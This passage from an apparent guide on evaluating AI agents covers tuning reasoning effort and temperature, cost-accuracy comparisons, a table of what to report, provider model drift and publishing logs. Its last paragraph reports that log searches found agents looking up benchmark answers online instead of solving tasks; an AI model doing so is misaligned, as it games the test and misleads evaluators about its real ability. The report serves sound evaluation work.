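Effort also interacts with temperature, as Gerstmayr and colleagues saw with gpt-oss:20b. If a model accepts both settings, the evaluator should choose the effort level first and then sweep the temperature at that level. This may miss the best combination, but it takes fewer attempts than testing every pair. With three effort levels and five temperatures, the evaluator would test eight settings instead of 15.

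If one model has only three effort levels to try and another has five temperatures, their tuning budgets are not quite equal. Under the same assumptions as before, picking the best of three settings gives an average real gain of about 2.5 points, compared with 3.4 for the best of five. This difference of about one point is too small to matter in most agent evaluations.

Evaluators can also compare models at the same cost instead of the same effort. Kapoor and colleagues plot accuracy against cost and mark the agents that no other agent beats on both. On ScienceAgentBench, a test of data analysis, o4-mini and GPT-5 both scored 30%, but o4-mini cost about a fifth as much. Such a plot can include every effort level of every model, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which levels are equivalent. Because the results depend on prices, which change, Kapoor and colleagues also plot accuracy against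 token use.

### What to report

Readers can judge a comparison only if they know how the evaluator chose the settings for each model. According to the network's guide, evaluators should record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the evaluation code and all relevant settings. For agents with separately tuned settings, a report should include at least the following.

| Item | What to state |
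|---|---|
| Purpose | What the comparison is meant to show, and whether it uses shared, recommended or tuned settings |
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of the runs |
| Scaffold | Version, prompt and tools, and any model its authors used while developing it |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k for each model, or "provider default" where the evaluator could not set them |
| Reasoning effort | The level and, if known, the token budget behind it |
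| Limits | Tokens, steps and time, and the share of attempts that reached each limit |
| Attempts | Repeats per task, k, submissions per attempt and feedback after each submission |
| Tuning | Every setting tried, its score, the attempts used for each model, the tasks and the rule for choosing |
| Results | Scores at default and chosen settings, the gap between models and its standard error |

Providers can serve different versions of a model under the same name. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights at the same address without notice. Services such as OpenRouter could by default send requests to copies of a model that hosts had compressed to different degrees. If an evaluator tests one temperature in March and another in May, a change at the provider could look like an effect of temperature. Evaluators can reduce this risk by testing all the settings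 in the same period and in mixed order.

The tuning record should cover the models that did badly as well as the winner. If a company reports trying 40 settings for its own model and one for a rival's, readers can discount the result. Results for individual tasks are also worth publishing, because they let others recalculate the comparison with a different k or set of tasks. If every model has run at the same few temperatures, readers can compare them at a shared temperature or at each model's best one.

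Evaluators should publish full logs where they can, though this may be unsafe for some hacking or biology tasks. Kapoor and colleagues released theirs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. They used a language model to search the logs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving the task. The search also showed that one of their customer-service scaffolds had leaked test data to the agent, so they dropped it from the analysis, though they had already paid for those runs.
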